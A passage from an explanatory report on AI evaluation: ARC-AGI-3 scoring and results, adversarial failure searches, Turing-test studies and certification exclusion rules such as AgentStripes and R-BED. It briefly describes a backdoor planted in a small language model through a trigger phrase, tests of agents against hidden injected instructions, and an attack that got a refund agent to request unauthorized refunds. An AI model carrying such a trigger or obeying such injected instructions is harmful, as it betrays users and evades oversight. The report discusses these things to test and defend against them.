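(The equation in the technical paper also squares the 1.15, but the text caps a level score at 115%.) Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can think for any length of time between them. Because of the square, a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%.

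The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. It cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Suppose a game has five levels, and a system finishes the first three with level scores of 1, 0.25 and 1 before getting stuck. Its score is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) / 15 = 30%,

which is below the limit of 6/15, or 40%, for finishing three levels. The overall result is the average over all the games.

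A system that finishes every level of every game at half the human efficiency scores 25%, while one that completes the first three of five levels at human efficiency and fails the rest scores 40%. That ranking is defensible for a test of how fast a system learns, but a buyer who only wants the job finished would rank the first system higher.

To save money, testers stop a system once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The technical paper calls the effect on scores negligible, because such slow play would earn at most 4% for that level anyway. But players must complete the levels in order, so a system that is stopped on one level also loses the points it could have earned on later ones. A system that needs six times the baseline on level 1 but could play the other four levels at human efficiency would score zero instead of about 94%.

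The formula also barely measures how far a system exceeds the human baseline. Using 7% fewer actions than the baseline is enough for the maximum level score, so using half as many does not raise the score.

### From under 1% to 100%

Leading scores rose from almost nothing to the maximum in less than eight months:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
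| May | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 9 July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% |
| 17 November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00% |

The March figure comes from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the May figure from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and the rest from ARC Prize's results. The change of baseline in April makes little difference, since the best model at launch scored 0.50% under the new rules. The harness matters more, but GPT-6 Astra still scored 62.7% with the standard one, twice the best score in July.

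The squared formula could explain part of the suddenness, because it turns a steady fall in the number of actions into a steep rise in the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* suggests that this was not the main cause. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to solve games while still using many more actions than people. Instead, leading models tended either to misunderstand a game or, once they understood it, to play it about as efficiently as a person. Scores therefore probably rose mainly because models understood more games.

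Systems that anyone can download have improved too. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, the first milestone winner in ARC Prize's 2026 competition scored 1.21% on hidden games, running on a single graphics chip with no internet access. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that the final winner scored 72.56%.

Skill at one kind of unfamiliar puzzle has not always carried over to another. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Differences in the scoring rules exaggerate this gap. Still, anyone who took the two older tests as evidence of a general ability to learn new rules would have badly overestimated this model.

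### What a perfect score shows

Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that François Chollet, who designed the tests, said in April, before the jump, that any rapid improvement would be real progress toward AGI. ARC Prize said much the same in September but declined to call GPT-6 Astra AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games cover only a small part of that.

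The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and a system can learn what a key does by pressing it once. By contrast, a supplier may ignore one reminder and answer an identical one a week later, so a system would need many trials to learn which wording works best. The games are also closed-ended, because each level has a definite winning state. A research project or a business has no such state, and people may disagree about whether it is going well. A system that is excellent at finding fixed rules and reaching fixed goals could therefore still be poor at work that lacks both.

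The sample is also small. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 hidden games, and by the rule of three, a perfect record on them would show only that the failure rate on similar games is below about 5%. All 55 games come from one studio and share a format.

Within those limits, the result is strong evidence that leading models can learn new rules from little experience. With the harness that preserved its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It kept compact notes on where objects were, how they interacted and what it planned to do next. The model worked out dozens of hidden games in fewer moves than people, which counts against the claim that AI systems can only repeat what they have practiced.

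"Little experience" here means few moves in the game, not counting the model's training or the computing it does between moves. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while human players cost about $13 per attempt before bonuses. A firm that wants a system to learn from a handful of corrected invoices may care only about the number of corrections, but it also has reason to check the price.

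The models may also learn differently from people. Liu and Warrier (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public games and compared them with language models. Half of the successful human runs involved qualitative descriptions of the game, against 14.3% of the successful model runs. If models depend on tracking exact positions and rules, they may do worse in situations that nobody can describe exactly, though these games cannot test that. Liu and Warrier recommend that future tests include worlds that contradict familiar assumptions, and problems that a player can solve only by gathering evidence over time.

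## Searching for failures with adversarial tests

A random battery is good at measuring how often a system fails but poor at finding rare failures. Adversarial testing searches for those failures. People or programs choose tasks that the system seems likely to get wrong, then use its answers to choose the next ones.

Suppose Tally, the invoice system, fails on one invoice in 10,000. The chance that a random battery of 1,000 invoices catches at least one failure is

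1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

Now suppose an experienced bookkeeper picks awkward invoices, and Tally fails on one in 100 of those. The chance of at least one failure in 1,000 is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%.

The bookkeeper can do even better by following up on failures. If Tally misreads a credit note, the bookkeeper might next try credit notes in foreign currencies, and may find that Tally always gets that type wrong.

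The rate at which ordinary customers will see a failure has to come from a random sample. The bookkeeper's 1% doesn't estimate that rate, because ordinary customers don't choose invoices to cause trouble. A firm worried about fraud should give more weight to the adversarial search, since fraudsters choose their invoices carefully.

### Rules to fix in advance

Searchers and developers are likely to argue about the results unless they agree on the rules first. The rules should specify who will search, since a bookkeeper will think of invoices that a programmer would not, and a developer's own staff have a reason not to search too thoroughly. The rules should limit both hours and attempts, because a program can try far more invoices in a day than a person can. They should also specify whether searchers may only send the system invoices or may also examine its training data and internal calculations.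 The developer must leave the system unchanged until the search ends.

Defining a valid failure is harder. A single wrong answer may be bad luck, and searchers who try many kinds of task will see many such answers. Suppose a system gets 95% right on every kind of task. Searchers try 200 kinds, five times each, and call a kind a weakness if the system fails at least three of the five. They have about a 21% chance of finding at least one weakness that does not exist. They can guard against this by testing each suspected weakness again on five new examples. If the weakness is not real, the system will fail three or more of those only about 0.1% of the time.

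If the claim is that the system can do what people can do, someone must also check that people can do the task. Disputes should go to a referee who works for neither side.

The number of failures needed to refute a claim depends on the claim. One double payment refutes "Tally never pays the same bill twice", but one misread invoice does not refute "Tally can handle ordinary invoices". If one failure were always enough, any system that ever made mistakes would fail a long enough search.

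### What an unsuccessful search shows

The value of finding nothing depends on how likely the searchers were to find something. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that the system has a weakness that would count. Let *d* be the probability that the team would find such a weakness if there were one. If the team finds nothing, the probability that the system has one anyway is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

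If *p* is 50%, an unsuccessful search cuts the probability to about 5% when the team's *d* is 95%, but only to about 44% when *d* is 20%. The rule of three cannot replace this calculation because it applies only to random samples, and searchers' attempts are not random.

Testers can estimate *d* by giving the team an older system with weaknesses that other people have already found. If the team finds 14 out of 20 in the time allowed, *d* is about 70% for weaknesses like those. It will probably be lower for a newer system, because developers tend to fix the obvious weaknesses first.

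### Shane Legg's two-stage test

In Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg proposes a two-stage test for "minimal AGI", his term for an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive things people can typically do. The system must first pass every task in a battery of perhaps thousands for which testers know typical human performance. A team then gets "a month or two" to find a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot. The team may look inside the system and use any method it likes. If it finds one such task, the system does not qualify. If it has found none after a few months, Legg would accept that the system is minimal AGI for most practical purposes.

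Legg had outlined the same idea in a 2023 interview with Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, but without the time limit or access to the system's internals. He conceded that an undiscovered gap might remain, but argued that it would not matter in practice if people could not find it "with some effort".

How much testing is enough depends on how widely people will use the system. A team of 20 working full time for two months puts in about 6,400 hours. A million users put in over 16,000 hours if each spends one minute with the system. They will give the system problems the team never thought of, even though most of them aren't looking for failures.

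A two-month search is also too short to test some of the abilities that matter most. In the 2025 interview, Legg named learning new skills over an extended period as a weakness of AI systems at the time, and pointed out that people learn a new job gradually. Testers cannot check in two months whether a system would master a job that takes people six months. Legg's other examples are much quicker to test, such as judging which of two cars in a picture is bigger when one is farther away, or counting the lines that meet at a point in a network diagram.

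The proposal does not define "typically". If a system fails a task that 60% of adults can do, one referee might count it as a valid failure and another might not. The proposal also does not specify the size of the team or the skills its members need.

The ARC puzzles and games show how such a search can proceed over several years. In Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, an interviewee describes ARC-AGI-2 as going further into what people can do and AI cannot. Its puzzles take people a minute or two, while the earlier ones took about five seconds. The games of ARC-AGI-3 then exposed a gap that the earlier tests had not, though it has since closed.

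### Failures that ordinary inputs never trigger

Access to a system's internals matters most when nothing in the test data triggers the failure. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove a theorem about such cases in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*. They take a reliable model and make a copy that gives heavy weight to one extra input feature. That feature is zero in every test case, so the two models give identical answers and score the same on accuracy and every other measure based on those answers. In their demonstration, switching the feature on after testing left the reliable model 82% accurate and the copy 41% accurate.

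They also tried this with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, by planting a rare trigger phrase in its training data. Results on clean test data stayed about the same as for an untampered model, but the success rate of attacks using the phrase rose from 39% with no planted examples to 99%.

The theorem applies to conclusions drawn from a fixed sample of test data. Testers who choose their own inputs could find the trigger by chance, but this is unlikely. A trigger made of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, for example, could take a trillion forms. Shakhovska and colleagues argue that testers therefore need evidence of how the model reaches its answers. In the theorem, that evidence is how strongly the output responds to small changes in each feature.

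Their method exposes the altered copy, but it would not expose every hidden trigger. For example, if a feature has no effect until it passes a threshold, small changes below that threshold will not affect the output. An unsuccessful search is better evidence when the searchers have full access, but they can still miss failures.

### Combining several stresses

Searchers can also combine difficulties that a system handles well separately. Suppose Tally gets 95% of clean, familiar invoices right, and the standard is 85%. Unfamiliar layouts lower its accuracy by six percentage points, and poor scans lower it by seven. Tally passes with either problem alone, at 89% and 88%, but fails with both, at 82%, even though neither problem makes the other worse.

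Shakhovska and colleagues studied combined stresses by training text classifiers to predict which of 30,066 Telegram messages about war people would forward widely. They varied the amount of training data and how much later the test messages were. Each combination of conditions had to pass two gates:

- **Prediction:** The model gives a set of possible answers that should include the right one 90% of the time, and it must manage at least 88%.
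- **Explanation:** The pattern of features the model relies on must stay close to a reference pattern, with a distance of at most 0.20.

The passage of time affected the first gate. With 2,400 training messages, the share of sets that included the right answer fell from 93% in January to 82% by May. Cutting the training set from 4,000 messages to 300 affected the second gate, raising the distance from 0.13 to 0.33. Each stress had little effect on the other gate, so a tester who checked only one gate would have missed one of the problems.

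To see whether stresses compound, the researchers combined scarce data with wrong labels in the training set and fitted

error = *e*₀ + *aσ* + *bρ* + *cσρ*,

where *σ* and *ρ* are the amounts of the two stresses. A positive *c* would mean that together they do more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

| Data | Estimate of *c* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram messages | −0.03 | −0.07 to 0.01 |
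| 36,642 Reddit posts about climate | −0.03 | −0.07 to 0.00 |
| Breast cancer records | +0.03 | −0.10 to 0.13 |

The effects on error were therefore roughly additive. Even so, a model passed both gates in a much narrower range of conditions under combined stress, because the second stress could make it fail the gate it still passed under the first.

If the effects of different stresses usually add together, testers could measure four stresses separately, predict the results for all 11 combinations, and check a few of the predictions. These estimates cover only one pair of stresses on fairly simple classifiers, so testers of large AI systems should measure the important combinations directly.

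### Interviews in the Turing tradition

In the test the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge has typed conversations with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and tries to tell which is which by searching for anything that reveals the machine.

AI systems can now pass short versions of the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) gave judges five minutes to talk to a person and a machine at the same time. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang, and 36% of the time without that persona.

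More time did not help these judges much. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes a repeat of the experiment with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations. Judges picked Meta's LLaMa 3.1, playing a persona, 56% of the time, the same as in the five-minute version.

The judges were not very good at finding failures. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, which serves the same purpose as an older system with known weaknesses. Judges mistook it for the human 23% of the time after five minutes and 17% after 15. Most judges made small talk, although unusual remarks worked better for exposing the machine.

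Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, tried to improve the search by using a quiz to screen out inattentive participants and paying both the judge and the hidden person a bonus if the judge got the answer right. An off-the-shelf model passed a simple two-minute test with one chat window but failed their five-minute test with two windows. They changed several things at once, so the result does not show which change mattered. A proposal in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) is to run a first round to find the best judges and use only them in the second.

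Language models can also act as judges. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gives them 557 pairs of recorded conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiments. This is much cheaper than recruiting people, but the models cannot ask follow-up questions, so the benchmark measures how well they recognize a machine, not how well they search for its failures.

### Bets on longer interviews

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor have a bet on a much longer version, with $20,000 at stake according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). Kurzweil wins if a computer passes by the end of 2029. The rules, which Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out, call for three judges, three people and one computer. Each judge interviews each of the four by text for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in one trial. The computer must meet two conditions:

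- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- When the judges rank all four from least to most human, its median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the three people.

These rules do not state how many trials the computer must pass, though a session has at least three. If the judges could only guess, the computer would meet the ranking condition in about 56% of trials. In a three-trial session, its chance of meeting the condition would be about 18% if it had to do so in every trial and 92% if one were enough. A committee is supposed to write more detailed rules, and it should set the pass requirement before anyone runs the test.

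| Rule | Legg's second stage | Kurzweil–Kapor bet | Jones and Bergen's five-minute test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searchers | A team of unspecified size | Three judges chosen by a committee | Students and paid online participants |
| Time | A month or two | Two hours per interview | Five minutes for both conversations |
| Access | Anything, including internals | Text chat | Text chat |
| Valid failure | A cognitive task that people can typically do | Seeming less human than people | Seeming less human than one person |

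Kurzweil's bet was still open in October 2025, when 525 forecasters answering a question by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the chance of a computer passing at 85%. Passing a five- or 15-minute test does not settle the bet. Some people said the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test in 2014, but Kurzweil declined to count it, although an early pass would have won him the bet.

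In October 2025, the median forecast for another open question, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), was May 2029. To pass, the AI must be rated more human than at least a fifth of the human participants by at least half the judges. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) used a similar test to define AGI but raised the required share of participants from a fifth to a third. With five human participants, an AI that nobody could tell from a person would have an 83% chance of meeting the first threshold with a given judge and a 67% chance of meeting the second.

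More recent models may not have taken such tests. In its September 2026 review of GPT-6 Astra, AGI Society lists only "prior GPT evidence" for Turing's test.

Even a long interview is an awkward test of capability, because a judge can identify a machine by its strengths. A system that instantly multiplies two ten-digit numbers reveals that it is a machine, so it has to hide that ability to pass. Samotsvety acknowledges that judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had become very capable and economically valuable. Legg's search avoids this problem by counting only things the system cannot do.

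### Running the same search on people

People also fail when someone looks for their mistakes. Optical illusions fool almost everyone, and few people could answer trick questions for two months without a mistake. Many would not pass Legg's first stage. Someone with a 99.9% chance of reaching the typical standard on each of 5,000 independent tests would pass all of them less than 1% of the time. If nobody can pass a test, failing it does not show that an AI system is less capable than a person.

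The best reply to the objection that people fail too is to run the same search on a human control group. Suppose a team spends equal time looking for weaknesses in the system and in each of 20 people, using the same definition of a valid failure. If it finds six in the system and at least six in 15 of the people, weaknesses are no easier to find in the system than in most people. If it finds 30 in the system and no more than ten in any person, the fact that people also fail does little to excuse the system's failures.

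It is hard to compare AI systems with people fairly. People get tired and remember earlier questions, while testers can restart a system or run 100 copies of it. Testers can also examine a system's internals, but not a person's. The main comparison should therefore use only the kinds of access that work for both, and testers should separately report any weaknesses they find by examining the system's internals.

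A control group can also reveal problems with the judges. Rahimov and colleagues argue that no machine should beat real people in a properly run Turing test, because a perfect imitation would win only half the time. When judges choose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time, they are using a mistaken idea of how people behave.

*How to test for artificial general intelligence*, a proposal by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, applies the comparison to work. A judge designs several days of tasks for a subject who is either a computer or a skilled professional. The subject might train as a call center operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The judge has time to probe for weaknesses and can test some learning on the job. The test also avoids rewarding a system for imitating the way a teenager types. The drawback is that each trial takes days of a judge's time, and a reliable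 comparison needs many trials.

If a system does as well as people under such a search, that supports a claim of human-level ability, but it may not be enough to justify letting the system work unsupervised. This is because a trick that fools Tally will work at every firm that uses the same version, while a fraudster who learns how to fool one clerk may have to start again with the next.

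## Conditions that exclude a system whatever its score

An exclusion condition is a finding that bars a system from a level, or voids its evidence, whatever its other scores. Suppose Tally passes every test for Level 2, then sends one supplier's bank details to another. That mistake hardly changes its average across hundreds of good letters, but an exclusion condition can still bar it from the level.

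There are four kinds:

| Kind | Trigger | Effect | Example for Tally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | A single event | The system cannot hold the level | Tally reveals a supplier's bank details |
| Floor | A score below the minimum in any required area | The system cannot hold the level | Tally gets 70% on letters, where the minimum is 80% |
| Cap | Weak evidence | The system cannot rise above a set level | Only the developer has tested Tally, so it stays at Level 1 |
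| Voiding rule | Tainted evidence | The evidence does not count | An engineer corrected some of Tally's letters during the test |

A certificate should state which kind of condition applied, because a veto or a missed floor is a finding against the system, while a cap or a voided result means only that there is not yet enough evidence.

### One event that bars a level

The Autonomous AI Scale, the ten-axis ladder in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, has what looks like a veto for robots. Testers sort incidents into four grades and calculate

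safety score = 1 − (0.25*n*₁ + *n*₂ + 5*n*₃ + 20*n*₄),

where *n*₁ to *n*₄ are the numbers of near misses, minor, major and critical incidents per 100 hours of real operation, and the score cannot fall below zero. Under this formula alone, one critical incident in 10,000 hours would cost a robot only 0.2. Chojecki therefore adds a rule that any critical incident in the reporting period sets the safety score to zero. A critical incident is a severe injury, an uncontrolled hazard or a "standards breach".

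The zero then spreads. The embodiment score and the overall index are both geometric means, so they become zero too.

A robot that has severely injured someone could still clear every required axis threshold for AAI-4, the level for full AGI. Embodiment is optional at AAI-2, AAI-3 and AAI-4, and none of these levels sets a minimum for the index. Only AAI-5, the level for superintelligence, sets one, and it also requires a high embodiment score where embodiment applies.

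The robot could still lose its level indirectly, through the maintenance check. If its index was 0.60 before the injury, the index must stay above 0.48 to pass, but the injury reduces it to zero. If the evaluators have left embodiment out of the index because it is optional, the injury doesn't affect the index at all. The consequences of a severe injury therefore depend on how the evaluators set the weights. When the incident later drops out of the reporting period, the index jumps from zero back to 0.60, which could look like rapid self-improvement.

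The rule does not apply to software agents, because embodiment has zero weight for them. They have no safety score to lower, even if an agent empties a customer's bank account.

A veto built into the level avoids these problems. In AgentStripes, an eight-level scale for agent software, Naik and colleagues scan the published code for live passwords and access keys. If the scanner finds one in a known format, the release gets zero stripes, however good the rest is. When they tested the rule with a planted key and a supplied judge's answer that claimed strong protection, the fixed rule overrode the answer. None of the 30 real agents they assessed triggered the veto.

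Vetoes based on incidents also penalize developers who test more. If a robot causes a critical incident once in 10,000 hours on average, the chance of triggering the veto is about 1% in 100 hours of operation and about 63% in 10,000 hours. A ladder with such a veto should also set a minimum number of hours, so that developers can't avoid the veto by barely running the robot.

Some vetoes apply to missing evidence as well as to bad events. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) sets out rules for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, including rules for absolute claims. In its worked example, an invented customer-service agent can issue refunds, and one absolute claim is that no unauthorized refund ever goes through. A single such refund would refute the claim and bar full deployment. A lack of evidence from realistic operation also bars full deployment, so the agent gets only a pilot on 5% of support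 tickets for 30 days, behind controls that the model cannot override.

### A minimum in every area

Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, use floors to grade methods for auditing AI, not AI systems. They rate each method from 0 to 5 in governance, operations and audit, and a high level in one area cannot make up for a low one in another. They give credit only for what an assessor can check, so advice to keep a risk register scores lower than a defined format for one.

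None of the 13 existing methods graded reached Level 4 in all three areas (governance, operations and audit). Policy documents such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework often reached Level 2 for governance but got 0 for audit, because they do not define how to carry one out. Technical proposals for recording evidence typically reached Level 3 or 4 for operations but generally got 0 for governance, and averaging the scores would have hidden the zeros in both groups.

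Lupo and colleagues then graded their own method on the same ladder and gave it Level 4. It may deserve that level, but people who design both the floors and the method being graded can hardly avoid fitting one to the other. An outside assessor would make the result more convincing.

AgentStripes sets two groups of minimum requirements. To earn any stripes, an agent must have a documented purpose, instructions that let others run it, clear descriptions of its tools and no exposed secrets. To earn more than one stripe, it must also score at least 2 out of 3 on each applicable safeguard from a list of six. These include a limit on how long a run can continue, and human approval or another constraint before actions with real effects.

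These safety floors limited the levels of 20 of the 30 agents. Lowering the minimum from 2 to 1 would have changed the levels of 13 agents, whereas changing the scoring weights made almost no difference. Designers therefore have more reason to choose the floors carefully than to argue about the weights.

### Limits set by weak evidence

AgentStripes also caps the level according to the weakest evidence for any of the main safety behaviors:

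| Weakest evidence for a safety behavior | Highest level available |
|---|---|
| Documents or code | 2 |
| The developer's own test runs | 4 |
| A published test that anyone can rerun, or tests by the assessor | 6 |
| Tests independent of both the developer and the assessor | 7 |

The standard for a successful demonstration is high. To show that an agent ignores instructions hidden in documents or web pages, for instance, testers must run at least 20 attacks that the developer has not seen, each at least five times, and the agent must resist every time. An agent with an independent 99% chance of resisting each attempt would resist 100 in a row only 37% of the time.

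A related rule covers safeguards that exist only in a prompt. If a developer only tells the model to ask before making a payment, the safeguard scores at most 1 out of 3, because the model may ignore the instruction. The safety floor is 2, so the agent cannot receive more than one stripe. The rule is sensible but untested, because the researchers added it late and none of the judges in the trial received it.

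R-BED caps the credit for each safeguard, which Srivastava calls a control. A control is Present if it exists, Designed if someone has reviewed its design, Observed if tests show it works, and Verified if an independent party has confirmed those tests. A team that measures its own control can reach Observed but not Verified. If a system's failure could cause severe or irreversible harm, a control must be at least Observed, and Srivastava expects it to be Verified. A separate rule bars deployment of such a system if all the evidence comes from the team that built or runs it.

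*RAIL*, the nine-level readiness scale for AI projects, uses more caps than either. A language model first reads a description of a project and sets a provisional level based on where the technology has worked, from toy data to sustained operation. Six more model calls each look for one kind of gap, such as unclear goals, poor data or doubts about whether the project may lawfully use its data. Each gives a cap of 9 (no limit), 6 or 4. Then ordinary program code calculates

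level = min(provisional level, six caps, certification cap),

where the certification cap is 7 for a project in a regulated field that has no stated approval, and 9 otherwise. A final model call may lower the result but never raise it. In one case, the first call proposed level 7 for an image-analysis project because it was available to the public online. A cap brought it down to 4.

Four further rules govern the provisional level:

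- A system is only as ready as its least ready essential part. A mature speech recognizer connected to a new, barely tested planner gets the planner's level.
- Plans and hopes do not count, only what the project has demonstrated.
- A project does not inherit the maturity of a pretrained model it uses.
- If two neighboring levels both seem possible, the project gets the lower one.

The third rule matters a great deal for AI because many products combine a well-tested model with new software. Millions of people may have used the model without anyone testing the combination.

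However, RAIL lowers the level for a gap only if the description mentions it. One student's thesis on detecting tomatoes dropped from level 5 to level 4 because the student acknowledged that its real-world test images were unbalanced between categories. Without that sentence, it would have kept level 5. This rule is reasonable for classifying old documents whose authors never expected a grade, but it rewards concealment when people want a higher level. A certificate would be better modelled on either R-BED, which treats an unanswered question as unresolved and never as safe, or AgentStripes, which reports a range with the lower end first.

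RAIL's error handling can also raise a project's level. If one of the six calls returns an unreadable answer, the program treats it as finding no gap. A certifier should repeat the call or leave the level undetermined.

### Evidence that does not count

Suppose an engineer quietly corrected 40 of Tally's 100 letters before the laboratory graded them. The laboratory graded 83 letters as good, including 39 of the corrected ones. Voiding the corrected letters leaves 44 good ones out of 60, or 73%, which is below the 80% threshold. But the 95% interval runs from 61% to 83%, so this result doesn't establish whether Tally meets the threshold. The laboratory should withdraw the award and test again with fresh letters. Any penalty for the tampering should come under a separate rule, because counting the 40 letters as failures would give a score of 44%, which wouldn't measure Tally's performance.

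In AgentStripes, records of test runs that developers submit must match the exact version under assessment and be consistent with its code, and the assessor reruns a random sample where possible. Records that fail these checks are voided and count only as documentation, so an agent that depended on them would drop to two stripes. Skillfully forged records might pass, but they could earn an agent no more than four stripes, because the higher levels require tests that other people can run.

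The same scale applies a voiding rule to its own judges. Each judge is a language model that must quote the code or documentation it relies on, and the software discards any quotation it cannot find within three lines of the cited location. The software confirmed 99% of nearly 4,500 quotations. This check catches invented quotations, but it does not test whether a real quotation supports the rating.

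Evidence can also become invalid because the system changes. AgentStripes cancels the whole result after a new release, while R-BED cancels only what the change affects. In R-BED, each piece of evidence lists the components it depends on and how critical each one is. A major change to a critical component voids the evidence, a minor change requires a new test, and a small patch requires only a review. In the refund example, a major change to the model voids the evidence that over-limit refunds fail, but doesn't affect one of the four evidence records.

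This saves a lot of testing if the lists are right. A developer who forgets to list the model as a dependency will keep evidence that no longer holds, although R-BED requires a new test after any change larger than a patch if the list is empty. Many small patches can also add up to a different system without triggering a retest. Srivastava acknowledges this gap and leaves each organization to close it.

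### How consistently assessors apply the rules

An exclusion should not depend on who does the assessment. AgentStripes has the best evidence on this, though its judges all came from one family of language models and no human rated the same agents. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between panels on an agent's level fell from 0.79 when they saw the same files to 0.09 when they saw different ones. Agreement on whether an agent met the safety floors fell less, with panels reaching the same decision in 27 of 30 cases on the same files and 17 of 22 on different ones.

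Some floors were much more consistent than others. The table shows how often a second judge agreed when one judge had found that a safeguard fell short:

| Safeguard | Agreement on a shortfall |
|---|---|
| Code written by the agent runs in isolation | 88% |
| Actions with real effects need approval or some other constraint | 82% |
| The agent keeps untrusted content apart from instructions | 42% |
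| The agent reports its failures | 25% |

An assessor can usually establish whether a system has an isolated environment. The condition that an agent report its failures is vaguer, because it may be unclear whether an error recorded in a log that no user sees counts as reported. If a second judge disagrees with three out of four of the first judge's findings that an agent falls short, the condition is not yet reliable enough to decide certification.

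The evidence for RAIL is thinner. Its designers applied it to ten graduate theses with one language model and never repeated the assessment, so the trial cannot show whether a second run would give the same levels. They also compared it with a single call to the same model using the same rules. RAIL gave the same level as the single call on eight theses and one level lower on the other two. No expert had graded the theses, so nobody knows which method was right. RAIL took about six times as long, at 131 seconds per thesis.

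R-BED has no results yet. Srivastava proposes to test whether trained reviewers would agree with one another, and whether the rules block decisions that experts consider unsupported without also blocking many that they consider sound. Until someone runs those studies, nobody will know how many good systems the rules would exclude.

### The cost of many strict gates

Exclusion conditions that each seem reasonable can together exclude too many qualified systems. If each condition independently excludes 5% of qualified systems by mistake, ten conditions will exclude 40% of them, and 20 will exclude 64%. To hold the total at 5% with ten conditions, each could wrongly exclude only about 0.5%.

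If ten gates each wrongly fail 5% of good systems, the total share excluded depends on how much those failures overlap. It is 5% if the same systems fail every gate, and 50% if no system fails more than one. The real total is probably somewhere between, since a badly written instruction or a faulty harness can spoil several tests at once. Designers can estimate it by running all the gates on a few systems already known to be good.

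### Retests

The usual remedy is to let a system retake any gate it fails. This works very well for qualified systems, but it also helps unqualified ones, as it helped the weak medical students in Heidelberg.

Suppose a system is unqualified because it falls short of one of ten standards. It has a 20% chance of passing the test for that standard by luck and a 95% chance of passing each of the other nine tests. All results are independent.

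| Rule at each gate | Qualified systems refused | Unqualified systems awarded the level |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 40% | 13% |
| Up to two attempts | 2.5% | 35% |
| Up to three attempts | 0.1% | 49% |
| After a failure, two more tests, and the system must pass both | 4.8% | 22% |
| One attempt at a test about twice as long | 4.9% | 19% |

The 13% in the first row makes the strict rule look better than it is. The gate that matters lets through 20% of unqualified systems, and the figure drops to 13% only because the other nine gates wrongly fail more than a third of those. A ladder should not rely on those wrongful failures to make up for errors at the gate that matters.

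Whether to allow a simple second attempt depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If 100 systems apply and 80 are qualified, a second attempt prevents about 30 wrong refusals and adds about 4.5 wrong awards. It is therefore worth allowing unless a wrong award costs more than about 6.7 times as much as a wrong refusal. A firm that would lose $90,000 from a wrong award and $10,000 from a wrong refusal should allow only one attempt, while a firm choosing systems for a free trial should allow two.

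The policies in the last two rows are usually better than unlimited retakes. Requiring two further passes adds little testing, because few qualified systems fail a given gate the first time. The longer test takes more testing but produces slightly fewer wrong awards, provided that designers use the extra precision to lower the pass mark a little, so that only 0.5% of qualified systems fail each gate while an unqualified system's chance of passing stays at 20%.

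All these figures assume that each attempt uses new tasks. If tasks are reused, a system that always fails certain tasks will fail them again, and a developer who has seen the tasks can train on them. The certificate should list every attempt, since passing on the third attempt is weaker evidence than passing on the first.

If the developer changes the system between attempts, the second attempt tests a different system. A repair may break something that used to work, so the system should retake every gate the repair could affect, not only the one it failed. In Srivastava's example, the developers add a check outside the model that blocks large refunds. An independent reviewer then reruns the original attack along with ordinary requests and older tests. The attack still gets the model to request refunds, but none of 60 forced attempts goes through.

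Retests correct for chance, so they do not suit vetoes. A robot that causes one critical incident per 1,000 hours would complete 100 hours without one about 90% of the time, so a clean rerun would prove very little. Its developer should have to explain the incident, fix the cause and show that the fix works.

A system held back by a cap needs new evidence rather than another attempt. In the AgentStripes trial, the judges left 22 gate ratings blank, always because the file-selection software had not shown them material that was in the release. In three of these cases, the software had cut off long introductory documents after 6,000 characters. Showing the judges the missing material would take much less work than a full new assessment, and would not give an unqualified agent another chance to pass by luck.

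### What makes an exclusion defensible

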